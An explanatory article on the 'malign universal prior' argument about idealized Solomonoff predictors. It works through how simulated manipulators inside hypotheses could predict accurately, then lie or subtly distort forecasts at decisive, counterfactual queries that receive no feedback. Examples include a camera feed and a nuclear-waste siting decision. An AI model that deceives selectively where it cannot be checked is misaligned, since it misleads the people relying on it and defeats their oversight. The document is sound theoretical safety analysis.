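# How simulated manipulators could exploit rare and counterfactual queries to idealized predictors

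## How a program inside a predictor could contain an agent with aims

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form around 1970. A Solomonoff predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far and averages their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight.

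Some of those programs simulate whole universes, and some of the universes may contain intelligent life. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that beings in such a universe could have a reason to predict accurately for a long time and then give a false prediction at a moment that suits them, to influence whoever reads it. Any such beings would be there because the predictor considers every program, without anyone deliberately including them. This claim is known as the "malign" universal prior, where the universal prior is the set of weights that the predictor gives to programs before it sees any data.

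### A weighted average of all programs

The predictor needs a programming language that can express every computable procedure. This language is its universal machine, and it determines each program's length. A program *p* of ℓ(*p*) bits has the prior weight 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), so each extra bit halves the weight. No valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1.

The probability of a string of data *x* is then the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with *x*. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the formula as

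M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), over all *p* whose output begins with *x*.

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(*x*1) divided by M(*x*). A second description gives the same result up to a constant factor and is easier to work with. It treats each program as a hypothesis about the data that gives a probability to every possible next bit. After each bit, a hypothesis's posterior weight is its previous weight times the probability it gave to that bit, rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1 (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff induction*).

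Two toy hypotheses illustrate the rule. Hypothesis F is 3 bits long and models the data as flips of a fair coin. Hypothesis O is 5 bits long and always predicts 1 with certainty. The data are 1, 1, 1.

| Data so far | F: prior × fit | O: prior × fit | Posterior weight of F | Posterior weight of O | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/8 | 1/32 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
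| 1 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/64 | 1/32 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

Such changes in weight can be counted in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. F starts two bits ahead of O because it is two bits shorter. It loses one bit to O with every 1 that arrives, so after three 1s it is one bit behind. The more confident a hypothesis is in a wrong prediction, the more weight it loses. If a 0 came fourth, O's weight would drop to zero and stay there, because O had ruled out a 0. A more cautious O that had given a 0 a chance of 1/1,024 would survive, but it would lose nine bits to F, which had given it a chance of 1/2. This O would go from about one bit ahead of F to about eight bits behind.

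If a computable random process generates the data, the predictor's probabilities converge, with probability 1, to the true ones. The choice of universal machine matters less as data accumulate, because any universal machine can simulate any other using a translating program of fixed length. But that program can be long. Sterkenburg points out that the probabilities two machines assign to a given finite string can differ by any factor, so a program that is short in one language may be extremely long in another.

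### An ideal that no computer can run

Nobody can build a Solomonoff predictor, because computing M(*x*) exactly requires knowing which programs eventually print *x*, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will.

Any predictor that a computer can run misses some computable pattern, so faster hardware or a cleverer algorithm would not remove the limit. Sterkenburg presents an argument for this that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any such predictor, a program can compute the predictor's forecast at each step and output a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The program's output is a computable sequence that the predictor never learns.

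People study the ideal anyway because it marks a limit. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, call it a formal optimum for inference with infinite computing power. They prove that if the predictor has all the background information its user has, a rival can beat it only to the extent that the rival's code contains further information about the data. They also see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate the ideal. One of their examples is a neural network that other researchers trained on the output of random programs until it imitated Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg, however, argues that if a universal method must both learn every computable pattern and be computable itself, no universal method exists, and that coming close does little to make up for this.

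The idealized predictor is useful for studying manipulators because it has no limits on computing, which lets one ask what the preference for short programs leads to on its own. Some writers think the answer carries over to predictors that could exist. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, thinks the danger threatens any sufficiently powerful system that prefers simple explanations, reasons well enough to guess what simulators would want, and frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations. Each such hypothesis needs a bridge rule that links a model of the world to the system's own stream of data.

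### Running time costs nothing

The weight 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) depends only on a program's length. Two equally long programs have the same prior weight even if one prints its answer after ten steps and the other needs 10^100 steps. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which does not fit the ordinary idea of simplicity. He proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing the data instead.

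When running time isn't penalized, the shortest program for a modest task may be a huge simulation. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu 2020), the standard exposition of Christiano's argument, lists four programs that could predict what a certain person will type next. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole Earth. A third simulates the universe from its beginning and reads off the typing. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and reads off the typing from their simulation.

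The universe may well be shorter to describe than the Earth, since its laws and starting state could be simple while the Earth's present state is not. The output rule, the part of the program that says which events in the simulated world to read out as predictions, takes many bits because it must pick out one keyboard from an entire cosmos. A program that simulates the other universe could be shorter overall if that universe's laws were simpler than ours and its inhabitants had already found the keyboard.

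Xu uses an analogy from programming to explain why the shortest program might be so roundabout. Suppose a version of Python required every letter of a command to be written ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. For nearly every task, the shortest program in the awkward language would then be a call to exec followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. This would bypass any safety feature that the awkward language has and ordinary Python lacks. Similarly, the shortest program for a stream of data might simulate a universe with inhabitants, and the program would then contain their aims too.

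### How long a program for an inhabited universe would be

Xu estimates the length from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change in steps according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules fit in a few lines, but they can generate patterns as complicated as any computation.

The estimate has three parts. The rules take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes depending on the programming language, based on code by hobbyists who compete to write the shortest programs. Xu uses the smallest figure, reasoning that manipulators could concentrate on users whose universal machine gives the manipulators' universe a short description, and adds a friend's opinion that the 6-byte version contains closer to 4 bytes of information. A starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square of cells takes 64 bits, or 8 bytes. An output rule such as "read this cell every so many steps" takes perhaps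 2 more. The total is about 16 bytes, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

These are guesses, as Xu acknowledges. The weakest is the one about the starting pattern. Xu supports it by citing a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game, but growth and copying are far simpler than intelligent life, and Xu gives no example of an 8-by-8 pattern that leads to it. The range is also far wider than it looks. Ten bytes are 80 bits and 1,000 bytes are 8,000 bits, so the prior weight of an inhabited universe could lie anywhere between 2^(−80) and 2^(−8,000). That uncertainty of nearly 8,000 bits would outweigh most of the other considerations in the debate.

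Xu replies that the absolute length of the manipulators' program matters little. It only has to be short compared with the other programs that predict the data equally well, which must also specify their own physics and output rule. That is the right comparison, but the 16 bytes cover only a universe with inhabitants and a place to read from. The inhabitants still have to produce the particular stream that the user feeds to the predictor, out of all the streams they might have aimed at. Each doubling of the number of streams among which they divide their efforts adds the equivalent of one bit to the program's length.

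### Why the inhabitants would bother

Suppose that life evolves in such a universe, spreads, and works out its physics. If the laws are simple, the inhabitants can infer that they exist inside short programs, and therefore that their behaviour shapes part of the universal prior. They can then look for simple output rules. Xu suggests that in the Game of Life, a cell that was alive at the very start is easier to specify than most others, so the inhabitants might take control of the area around it and make the cell output correct predictions of somebody else's data. This need not disturb the rest of their civilization, because most of their influence on the prior would come from a few small regions.

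The inhabitants gain influence over decisions made outside their world. Someone who asks a predictor which program to write and run next would be an attractive target, because a well-chosen false answer could lead that person to create a system that serves the inhabitants' values. A simulated manipulator is an agent who shapes a hypothesis's predictions to influence the people who use them. A deviation is a false prediction that the hypothesis could have got right. An honest hypothesis models the source of the data and contains no agent trying to influence the user.

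Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then switch to lying without needing extra bits for the switch, because its inhabitants decide to lie by reasoning about their situation. A switch written as a line of code would make the program longer than one that simply predicts correctly. Manipulators still start with a 10-bit disadvantage if the inhabitants of only one such simulated universe in 1,024 choose to try to manipulate the predictor.

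Their plan also requires a lot of their world. According to *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), their universe must be simple, evolve intelligence fairly early (very late moments may take too many bits to point to), have plenty of computing power, and produce beings who care a great deal about influencing other universes. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of idealized agents and was long sceptical of the argument, no longer finds an obvious logical flaw in it but still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

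A further difficulty is that the predictor is uncomputable. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) points out that beings inside a program can do only what a program can do, so they can neither run the universal prior nor exactly simulate anyone who uses it. It is then unclear what it would mean for them to search for worlds in which people consult it. They might manage with approximations, since they need only a good guess about which predictions matter to someone. How good a guess they could make is an open question.

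### Weight at the query and the price of a false answer

Even if the mixture contains such agents, whether they can do harm depends on how much posterior weight they hold when the query arrives and how much of that weight they would lose by answering falsely.

Suppose a user asks whether a plan will end in disaster. The honest hypotheses assign this a 99% chance, and the manipulators' hypotheses assign it 1%. If the manipulators' hypotheses have 0.1% of the total weight, the predictor answers 98.9% and the user is warned. If they have 99.9% of the weight, it answers 1.1%.

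Suppose the user goes ahead and the disaster happens. If the predictor receives the true answer as feedback, the manipulators' weight falls by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits, relative to that of the honest hypotheses. If the user instead heeds a warning and drops the plan, nobody finds out what would have happened, so the manipulators lose no weight for having lied.

Manipulators' success depends on both how much weight they have and how much they lose by lying. Those with nearly all the weight may still lose too much from a single lie that the user later checks, and those who can lie without losing any may have too little weight to move the average. Their best opportunity is a decisive query, one whose answer the user will act on with large consequences, especially if it is also a counterfactual query, which asks what would happen under a condition that usually nobody brings about. Manipulators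 who cannot tell the decisive query from a thousand routine ones must either lie on many of them, losing weight whenever the truth is observed, or keep telling the truth.

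## A camera feed with one false prediction

Christiano set out the argument in 2016 using a camera as the example. Suppose that in 2020 someone builds a camera for an AI system, records the camera's output as a long string of bits, and gives the string to a Solomonoff predictor. The owner then bases economically important decisions on the predictor's forecast of what the camera will record next. For example, if the camera faces a screen of grain prices, forecasting its pictures involves forecasting those prices.

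Simulated manipulators could exploit this predictor by first predicting the camera's bits accurately, so that their hypotheses survive while worse ones lose weight. Then, at a moment that suits them, they could predict something false, giving up some of their weight in exchange for influence over the owner. Christiano expects that some groups of such agents would predict accurately forever, but that most would have aims of their own and would eventually distort a prediction to serve those aims.

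### Why the manipulators might start ahead

The honest hypothesis for the camera is long mainly because it has to specify the camera. Christiano points out that, besides the laws of physics, it needs a bridge rule that describes how the sensor turns light into bits, where in the universe the sensor is, and how it moves.

The manipulators' program instead has to specify a universe that produces intelligent life and an output rule that the inhabitants can control. Christiano thinks that both take little code. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules, and Christiano guesses that one with two to four internal states could run a universe rich enough for life.

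The inhabitants must also choose this camera's data from all the streams they could predict. They can ignore streams that nobody uses and concentrate on those that someone gives to this predictor before an important decision. Christiano calls this reweighting the anthropic update.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program could read a stream of bits from 2^300 places in our universe, and that only 2^100 of those streams inform an important decision made with this predictor. The honest hypothesis needs about 300 bits to specify the camera. The manipulators divide their efforts among only the important streams, so singling out the camera takes them the equivalent of about 100 bits. If their universe, their output rule and their decision to try all this take 50 more bits to specify than our physics, they still start with a 150-bit advantage.

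Nobody knows the real numbers. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a universal machine that gives a particular group of manipulators a short description. Ignoring the other universes would be worth 20 to 30 bits. Xu also supposes that perhaps one decision in 1,000 is worth influencing, which adds 10 bits. Christiano suggests that the manipulators' share of the prior, among programs that do anything interesting, could exceed one in a million or one in a billion. That would be very large if the honest hypothesis needs hundreds of bits to find the camera.

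Christiano also argues that the manipulators' weight should grow, on average, as data arrive. If they spread their predictions over the important streams in proportion to how much each one matters, no other way of predicting can do better on average across those streams. But a hypothesis that specifies this one camera can still predict its data better than the manipulators do, although its description must include the bits needed to specify the camera. The comparison therefore still depends on the lengths of the two descriptions.

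A program without agents could in principle make the same anthropic update. It would search through possible worlds for streams that inform important decisions and predict those, and nobody inside it would have a reason to lie. Christiano answers that such a program would have to describe the universal prior in the prior's own programming language. Even a simple program that interprets its own language is usually much longer than the simplest universes one can write in that language. The inhabitants of such a universe work out the prior themselves, so the program for their universe needn't describe it. This comparison of program lengths is also a judgement, since nobody has measured them.

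### Predicting accurately, then lying once

As long as the manipulators predict accurately, they give the same probabilities as the honest hypothesis. Every new bit then multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same however many pictures arrive. If either side starts 20 bits ahead, it remains 20 bits ahead.

The manipulators could catch up only by predicting better than the honest hypothesis. If the honest hypothesis gave each correct bit a probability of 99% and the manipulators gave it 100%, they would gain about 0.0145 bits of weight each time and make up 20 bits in about 1,380 steps. But if the honest hypothesis models the camera correctly, they can't predict better than it does.

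The manipulators must also send the whole stream through their output rule, and Xu considers two obstacles to this. First, the simplest rules start reading at the beginning of time, long before anyone is alive to control what they read. But the honest hypothesis has a similar problem, since it must start reading when somebody switches the camera on, and some very late starting times have short descriptions. Second, a rule that reads a cell at every tick of the universe's clock would be too fast for inhabitants who were still working out what the camera sees. They could instead compute the whole stream in advance and send it later, unless their physics prevents them from controlling the cell that quickly.

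A false forecast of a picture concerns thousands of bits, but the manipulators can make one and lose only about 10 bits of weight. A hypothesis's weight depends on the probability it gave to the whole stretch of data, so they can give the true sequence of pictures a probability of 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand, and put nearly all the rest on a false one. They lose the 10 bits when the first bit that distinguishes the two sequences arrives, and they can then go back to predicting accurately. By that time the owner, who expected prices to collapse, may already have sold the grain.

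### A limit on the total error

Solomonoff prediction has a guarantee that seems to leave little room for such lies. The guarantee uses a measure of error called log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. The loss is zero if the predictor gave the true outcome a probability of 100%, 1 bit if it gave 50%, and 10 bits if it gave 1/1,024.

The guarantee follows from the fact that the predictor is a weighted average. Let *h* be any hypothesis in the mixture, *w* its prior weight, and *h*(*x*) the probability it gives to the data *x*. The mixture's probability M(*x*) is a sum of such terms, one for each hypothesis, and none of them is negative. The sum is therefore at least as large as the single term for *h*:

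M(*x*) ≥ *w* · *h*(*x*).

Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality and gives

−log₂ M(*x*) ≤ −log₂ *h*(*x*) + log₂(1/*w*).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss. M(*x*) is the product of the probabilities the mixture gave to each successive bit, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum of losses. Likewise, −log₂ *h*(*x*) is the total log loss of *h*. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of *h* by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) emphasizes that this holds for every possible string of data, without any assumption about where the data come from. Under the universal prior, a program of 1,000 bits has weight 2^(−1,000), so the mixture's total log loss exceeds that program's by at most 1,000 bits, however long the data continue.

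If the data come from a computable random process, the predictor's total expected excess error over a rival that knows the process is finite. Solomonoff proved the first result of this kind in 1978, for the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities. Their expected total over all time stays below a multiple of the length of the shortest description of the process. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this as the key result that justifies the method for long sequences with short descriptions. The actual total also rarely goes far beyond the limit. For a related measure of error, Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a probability of at most e^(−*c*/2) that the total exceeds the limit by *c*, which is about 0.7% for *c* = 10.

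The same derivation can start at any later time, with posterior weights in place of prior ones. From then on, the mixture's excess loss over the honest hypothesis is at most log₂(1/*w*), where *w* is now the honest hypothesis's posterior weight. This bound is 1 bit if the honest hypothesis has half of the total weight, and about 20 bits if it trails the manipulators by 20 bits. The owner cannot use the predictor's record to tell which case holds, because the honest hypothesis and the manipulators have so far made the same predictions.

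### When the errors fall and what they cost

The limit applies to the sum of the errors, which could be spread over a million predictions or concentrated in one. Under a limit of 20 bits, a predictor can lose nothing for a billion steps and then lose 10 bits at the next one. Sterkenburg explains a constant limit by saying that the loss per prediction must shrink faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of predictions made so far. This is a good guide when losses shrink steadily, but not in a case like this one.

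Hutter notes that total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance". Much stronger statements are possible for simple kinds of data. For example, an estimate of a coin's bias after *n* flips is typically off by about 1/√*n*, or about one percentage point after 10,000 flips. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, point out that no useful statement of this sort can be made about the Solomonoff predictor at a particular time, because it allows for every computable pattern.

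A long record does help, though. Chernov and colleagues prove a limit on the errors a predictor will still make after seeing some data. Up to a constant, this limit is the number of bits needed to describe the true source given those data, plus the bits needed to describe the number of observations.

They illustrate the difference with a single picture that repeats forever. It has 512 by 512 pixels, each with one of 256^3 colours, and no pattern that would shorten its description, so describing it takes about 6.3 million bits. The original guarantee allows roughly that many errors. But after the predictor has seen the picture once, the new limit allows only a constant number, because the data now contain all the information about the source.

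The same should hold for a camera with years of recordings, so far less error remains possible than the length of the honest hypothesis implies. But the constant is not zero, it depends on the universal machine, and the manipulators need only enough remaining error for a few false predictions.

A limit in bits does not translate directly into a limit on harm either. A 10-bit error in predicting the colour of a passing car counts the same toward the limit as a 10-bit error in predicting a financial crash. Hutter also proves a bound on the losses of someone who acts on the predictions, but it assumes that each loss lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that a person who knew the true source would lose nothing, and that the hypothesis describing it has a weight of 2^(−20). Then the total expected loss of someone who relies on the predictor is at most 2 ln(2^20), or about 28. If a loss of 1 represents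 bankruptcy, this bound is too loose to rule out even one bankruptcy.

### Two lies on a 20-bit lead

Suppose only two hypotheses have appreciable weight. The honest one predicts the truth with certainty. The manipulators' hypothesis starts 20 bits ahead, with 1,048,576 times as much weight. Whenever the manipulators lie, they give the truth a probability of 2^(−10), and the owner then observes the truth.

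| Lie | Manipulators' lead before it | Predictor's probability for the truth | Predictor's log loss | Manipulators' lead after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 bits | 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 10 bits |
| Second | 10 bits | 0.2% | 9.0 bits | 0 bits |
| Third | 0 bits | 50% | 1.0 bits | −10 bits |
| Fourth | −10 bits | 99.9% | 0.0 bits | −20 bits |

The first two lies almost completely determine the forecast, and they use up the lying hypothesis's lead over the honest one. The third still misleads the owner, who sees a 50% chance where the honest hypothesis alone would have given 100%. The fourth has almost no effect. The losses add up to 20 bits, the most the guarantee allows when the honest hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight. The predictor has therefore kept its guarantee, even though two of its forecasts were almost entirely wrong.

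If the manipulators instead start 20 bits behind, they have about a millionth of the weight and can move any forecast by at most about one part in a million. This limit holds at every query, however well they choose their moment and however much depends on the answer. Waiting for a decisive query lets them avoid wasting weight on lies that gain them nothing, but it gives them no additional weight.

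The example also shows that manipulators with a large lead can lose much of their weight while losing almost none of their influence. The first lie halves their lead in bits, but their share of the total falls only from 99.9999% to 99.9%. Christiano uses this to argue that manipulators need not try very hard. If they have 1,000 times as much weight as the honest hypothesis, they control 99.9% of the prediction. If they decided by a coin flip whether to take part at all, the ratio would fall to 500, and they would still control 99.8%. They could even take part with a probability of only 1%, which would reduce their lead by less than 7 bits and save nearly all the resources the attempt would otherwise take.

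Christiano's argument is therefore consistent with the theorem that the predictor eventually converges on the truth. He agrees that enough observations would refute the manipulators' hypotheses if the manipulators deliberately predicted badly, but by then they would already have influenced the prediction they cared about. If the owner never learns the right answer to the decisive query, the false prediction need not count against the manipulators' hypotheses.

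### Small distortions of an uncertain forecast

The lies in the table lose the manipulators a lot of weight because they contradict something the honest hypothesis predicts with certainty. Most economic forecasts are uncertain, so distorting them loses much less. Suppose the true chance of a rise in prices is 50%, the honest hypothesis assigns it 50%, and the manipulators assign it 60%. If prices rise, the manipulators gain log₂(0.6/0.5), or about 0.26 bits, because they gave the rise a higher probability. If prices don't rise, they lose log₂(0.5/0.4), or about 0.32 bits. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the manipulators lose about 0.03 bits on average.

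In general, if 50% is right and the manipulators say *q*, the expected cost is −½ log₂(4*q*(1 − *q*)) bits.

| Forecast when 50% is right | Expected cost of one forecast | Number of such forecasts that use up 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 bits | about 69,000 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | about 680 |
| 90% | 0.74 bits | about 27 |
| 99% | 2.33 bits | about 9 |

The penalty for a small distortion grows with the square of the change, so moving a forecast by ten percentage points carries about a hundred times the penalty of moving it by one.

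People choosing between two actions often have a threshold, so a small change in the forecast can reverse their decision. For example, an owner might build a new grain store only if the chance of a price rise is above 55%. Manipulators who move the forecast from 50% to 60% reverse that decision and lose only 0.03 bits on average. The owner learns very little from the outcome, since neither a rise nor a fall would be surprising under either forecast. Even manipulators with a lead of only a few bits could do this many times, but they still need a lead, or at least a large share of the weight. With 1% of the weight, their 60% would raise the overall forecast from 50% to only 50.1%.

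Manipulators may also work against each other. If two groups with equal weight want opposite decisions and one says 60% while the other says 40%, their average is 50%, and both have wasted their effort. Xu considers the objection that such efforts would generally cancel out, and that manipulators who foresaw this would not try. One reply is that a single simple universe may outweigh all the others, and another is that different groups will care about different decisions.

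Xu also suggests that 100 groups of equal weight could each exert influence with 1% probability, so that they rarely interfere with each other. That works if the other groups make no predictions while one exerts influence. If they still predict accurately, a single lying group has only 1% of the total weight and can move the forecast by at most one percentage point. The groups would do better to agree on a common lie. Xu mentions that they might do so through acausal trade, or bargaining between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's reasoning.

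### Whether a program that turns false must be longer

The prior itself might protect the owner, because an instruction to switch from accurate to false predictions would make a program longer. Xu discusses this objection under the name "malign implies complex".

It is correct for programs that have the switch written into them, and one of Hutter's results shows roughly how large the penalty is. If the predictor has seen only 1s, it gives a 0 at step *n* a probability of about 2^(−K(*n*)), where K(*n*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *n*. For a typical number near a million, K(*n*) is about 20 bits or more, so the predictor gives a sudden change at that step a chance of about one in a million or less. The chance is higher for a number with a short description, such as 2^20. Hutter compares this to the way people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000. A program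 written to give false predictions from an arbitrary date onwards would therefore trail the same program without the switch by at least the number of bits needed to specify the date, much like the manipulators who start 20 bits behind.

The manipulators' program needs no such instruction because, as Xu replies, its inhabitants decide to lie by their own reasoning. Similarly, a chess program can sacrifice its queen on move 23 without a line of code for that move, because it searches for winning moves. The manipulators' accurate predictions and their lie come from the same program, so removing the lie would not make the program shorter. Keeping the inhabitants honest would require extra code to restrain them.

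This answers the objection, but it compares the manipulators' program only with altered versions of itself. The honest hypothesis for the camera is a different program, which models our universe and finds the camera in it. That program could still be shorter, in which case the manipulators' program would have less weight at the start and would remain less likely. Whether the manipulators start with more weight depends on the anthropic update and on how briefly a program can specify their universe and output rule.

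Since no date is written into the manipulators' program, they also have to recognise the right moment for themselves.

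## An important decision whose right answer is never learned

The manipulators in the camera example lose weight when they lie because the camera later records what really happened. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used this to object to the whole argument in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. With enough data, a Solomonoff predictor does as well as the best program in any world that a computer could generate. Manipulators lose their weight if they lie, because they then predict worse than the best program, and they have no influence if they never lie. Wentworth concluded that the danger must disappear if the user supplies enough data before asking the predictor for anything.

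Xu had considered a weaker objection, that no agents can predict well in every possible world. Manipulators could overcome this limit by specializing in the worlds they want to influence. Wentworth's objection still applies to specialized manipulators, because the guarantee holds in each computable world separately.

### How much data is enough

Wentworth acknowledged that nobody can know how much data is enough, since the guarantee contains a constant that no general procedure can compute. More seriously, manipulators lose nothing while they predict accurately, as with the camera. Even a billion observations before the first important query would remove only the manipulators who lied during those observations, leaving any who waited for that query to lie.

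In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth gives another reason to expect data to help. Suppose the manipulators intervene only at pivotal moments, and that a pivotal moment is one with a short description. If "short" means under 20 bits, there are only about a million such descriptions, so at most about one in a thousand of the first billion moments can be pivotal. Pivotal moments therefore become rarer over time, and each one that passes without interference is evidence against the manipulators who would have interfered then. Wyeth thinks the user should eventually learn that no such interference is coming, but this could take many years, and the influence would be strongest around important decisions.

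Wei Dai, whose version of the argument Wyeth quotes, doubts that the manipulators' weight would fall at all. After interfering in one simulation, they could stop it and use the computing power for a new one that matches everything the user has seen so far. Wyeth answers that a hypothesis of this kind must also specify when the interference happens, and later moments tend to need longer descriptions. This seems right for the very long run, but the combined weight of all future moments shrinks extremely slowly.

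The convergence guarantee also has exceptions, because it holds with probability 1 rather than for every sequence. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik showed that a Solomonoff predictor can fail to converge on some sequences of fair coin flips that pass every algorithmic test for randomness. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends this result to a broader class of computable random sources. These sequences have a combined probability of zero, so manipulators can gain little from them.

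### When the world depends on the forecast

Wentworth qualified the objection himself. The guarantee covers computable worlds, and the predictor is uncomputable, so a world that contains the predictor or reacts to its forecasts may fall outside the guarantee. This could happen with AIXI, an idealized agent that chooses its actions using a Solomonoff-style predictor and so affects its own future data, or with a forecast that comes true because people believe it.

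The predictor fails most clearly in a world built to prove it wrong. Suppose a machine contains a copy of the predictor and always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor then never assigns the actual bit a probability above 50%, so its log loss is at least 1 bit at every step. Someone who knew how the machine worked and had another copy of the predictor would have no loss.

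The limit on the predictor's loss relative to each program in the mixture still holds here. A program that treats the bits as coin flips loses exactly 1 bit per step, and the predictor does only slightly worse. But no program in the mixture describes the machine correctly, so manipulators might have no accurate honest hypothesis to compete with.

Wentworth concluded that the danger depends both on the predictor's surroundings and on whether the mixture contains manipulators. He expected the danger to go away once researchers had a good general theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict.

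*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) provides part of such a theory. Each hypothesis is a program for a whole universe, which generates both an agent's observations and the agent's own actions. The programs can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer. In one version, a program can ask about the predictor's own forecasts, such as whether it gives a probability above 60% that the next symbol is a 1 after a certain history. This makes the predictor's definition circular, because the predictor averages programs whose behaviour depends on its forecasts. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of oracle answers exists.

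Randomness makes consistency possible. One example involves an older kind of oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do. A program could ask this oracle whether its own chance of printing a 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, and if the oracle always answered no, it would always print 1, so both answers would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. It therefore answers yes half the time, and the program prints 0 and 1 equally often.

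With either oracle, the predictor's forecasts converge to the truth with probability 1 in any universe in its hypothesis set, including universes that contain agents who use the predictor. This restores the guarantee that Wentworth said was missing, but it leaves the opportunity to lie when nobody will check. Convergence is guaranteed only for the history that actually unfolds, so the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can remain wrong forever. Accurate forecasts also don't always lead to good decisions. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead can keep falling short of the best plan by its own standards, at least for some choices of universal machine.

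The oracle might even help the manipulators. Beings inside an ordinary program can only approximate the predictor's forecasts, but if their program can consult an oracle about the predictor, they may be able to look up the forecasts.

The theory is also far from anything people could build, because its agents are uncomputable and must all share the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations would probably leave the true universe out of the set of hypotheses, in which case the convergence theorem would no longer apply.

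### Two conditions for a lie that costs nothing

Christiano replied to Wentworth that manipulation is still possible if some important decisions get no feedback and the manipulators can recognize which ones. They can then predict accurately everywhere else and lie only about those decisions. Christiano did not see how a better theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict would help, and he expected the same problem with a predictor based on an oracle.

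Suppose a government must choose where to bury nuclear waste. For years it has used a Solomonoff predictor to forecast the water level in a thousand wells, and has checked every forecast. Now it asks whether groundwater will reach the waste at a northern site within 10,000 years. The honest hypothesis assigns this probability 1. The manipulators want the government to choose this site, so they assign it a probability of about one in a thousand. If they are 10 bits ahead of the honest hypothesis, the predictor gives a probability of about 0.2%, and the government builds there.

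Nobody will give the predictor a water reading from 10,000 years in the future, so the manipulators keep their 10-bit lead. They could tell the same lie about other sites without losing any weight. Both of Christiano's conditions hold. The reply also assumes that the manipulators have enough weight to move the forecast, and here they do.

Without the first condition, the government learns every answer promptly and can undo its mistakes. The manipulators still recognize the important questions, but each lie reduces their weight, as it did with the camera. With a 10-bit lead they can mislead the government about twice, and it reverses both decisions. Christiano agreed that the malign prior would not be important if every important decision got feedback and people had time to recover from a catastrophe.

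Without the second condition, the manipulators know that one question in 1,000 is decisive and will get no feedback, but they cannot tell which one. To be sure of lying about it, they must lie about all 1,000, and they lose 9,990 bits on the other 999. If they instead lied about a random tenth of the questions, they would lose about 1,000 bits but have only a 10% chance of lying about the decisive one.

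Small distortions lose the manipulators far fewer bits. If they said 60% where 50% is right, they would lose an average total of only about 29 bits across all 999 questions. Manipulators with a 40-bit lead could do this and, on average, still be ahead, provided that a higher forecast suits them whichever question turns out to be decisive. Hiding the decisive question therefore protects the government well against outright lies but less well against small changes to uncertain forecasts.

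### Feedback that comes too late

The timing of feedback matters too. Suppose the manipulators start 10 bits ahead and tell one lie, which makes them lose 10 bits if the predictor receives the correct answer. The table shows what happens after the lie.

| When the truth arrives | Example | Manipulators' lead afterwards | Can the government undo its mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Will water reach the waste within 10,000 years? | 10 bits | No, since nobody finds out in time |
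| After irreversible harm | Will the waste poison the city's only water supply this year? | 0 bits | No |
| In time | Will the first barrels, which workers can still remove, leak this month? | 0 bits | Yes |

If the waste poisons the water supply, the manipulators lose the weight that gave them their lead, and the predictor's later forecasts improve. But manipulators who only wanted to influence this one decision have already succeeded. Losing weight matters to them only if they had other plans for it.

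The government could try to get feedback earlier by running a small test, such as injecting dye at the site and watching whether it reaches the city's wells. But manipulators who recognize the test can forecast the dye's path correctly and lie only about the waste. Early feedback protects the government only if the government can still reverse the decision the manipulators care about.

### Whether knowing the right answer is enough

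Wentworth accepted that feedback was central but understood it more broadly, as people's ability to tell which answer is right. If they can do this for every kind of problem that manipulators might recognize, they can add such problems and the right answers to the training data before they rely on the predictor. Feedback during use would then matter less, as would whether a mistake is catastrophic.

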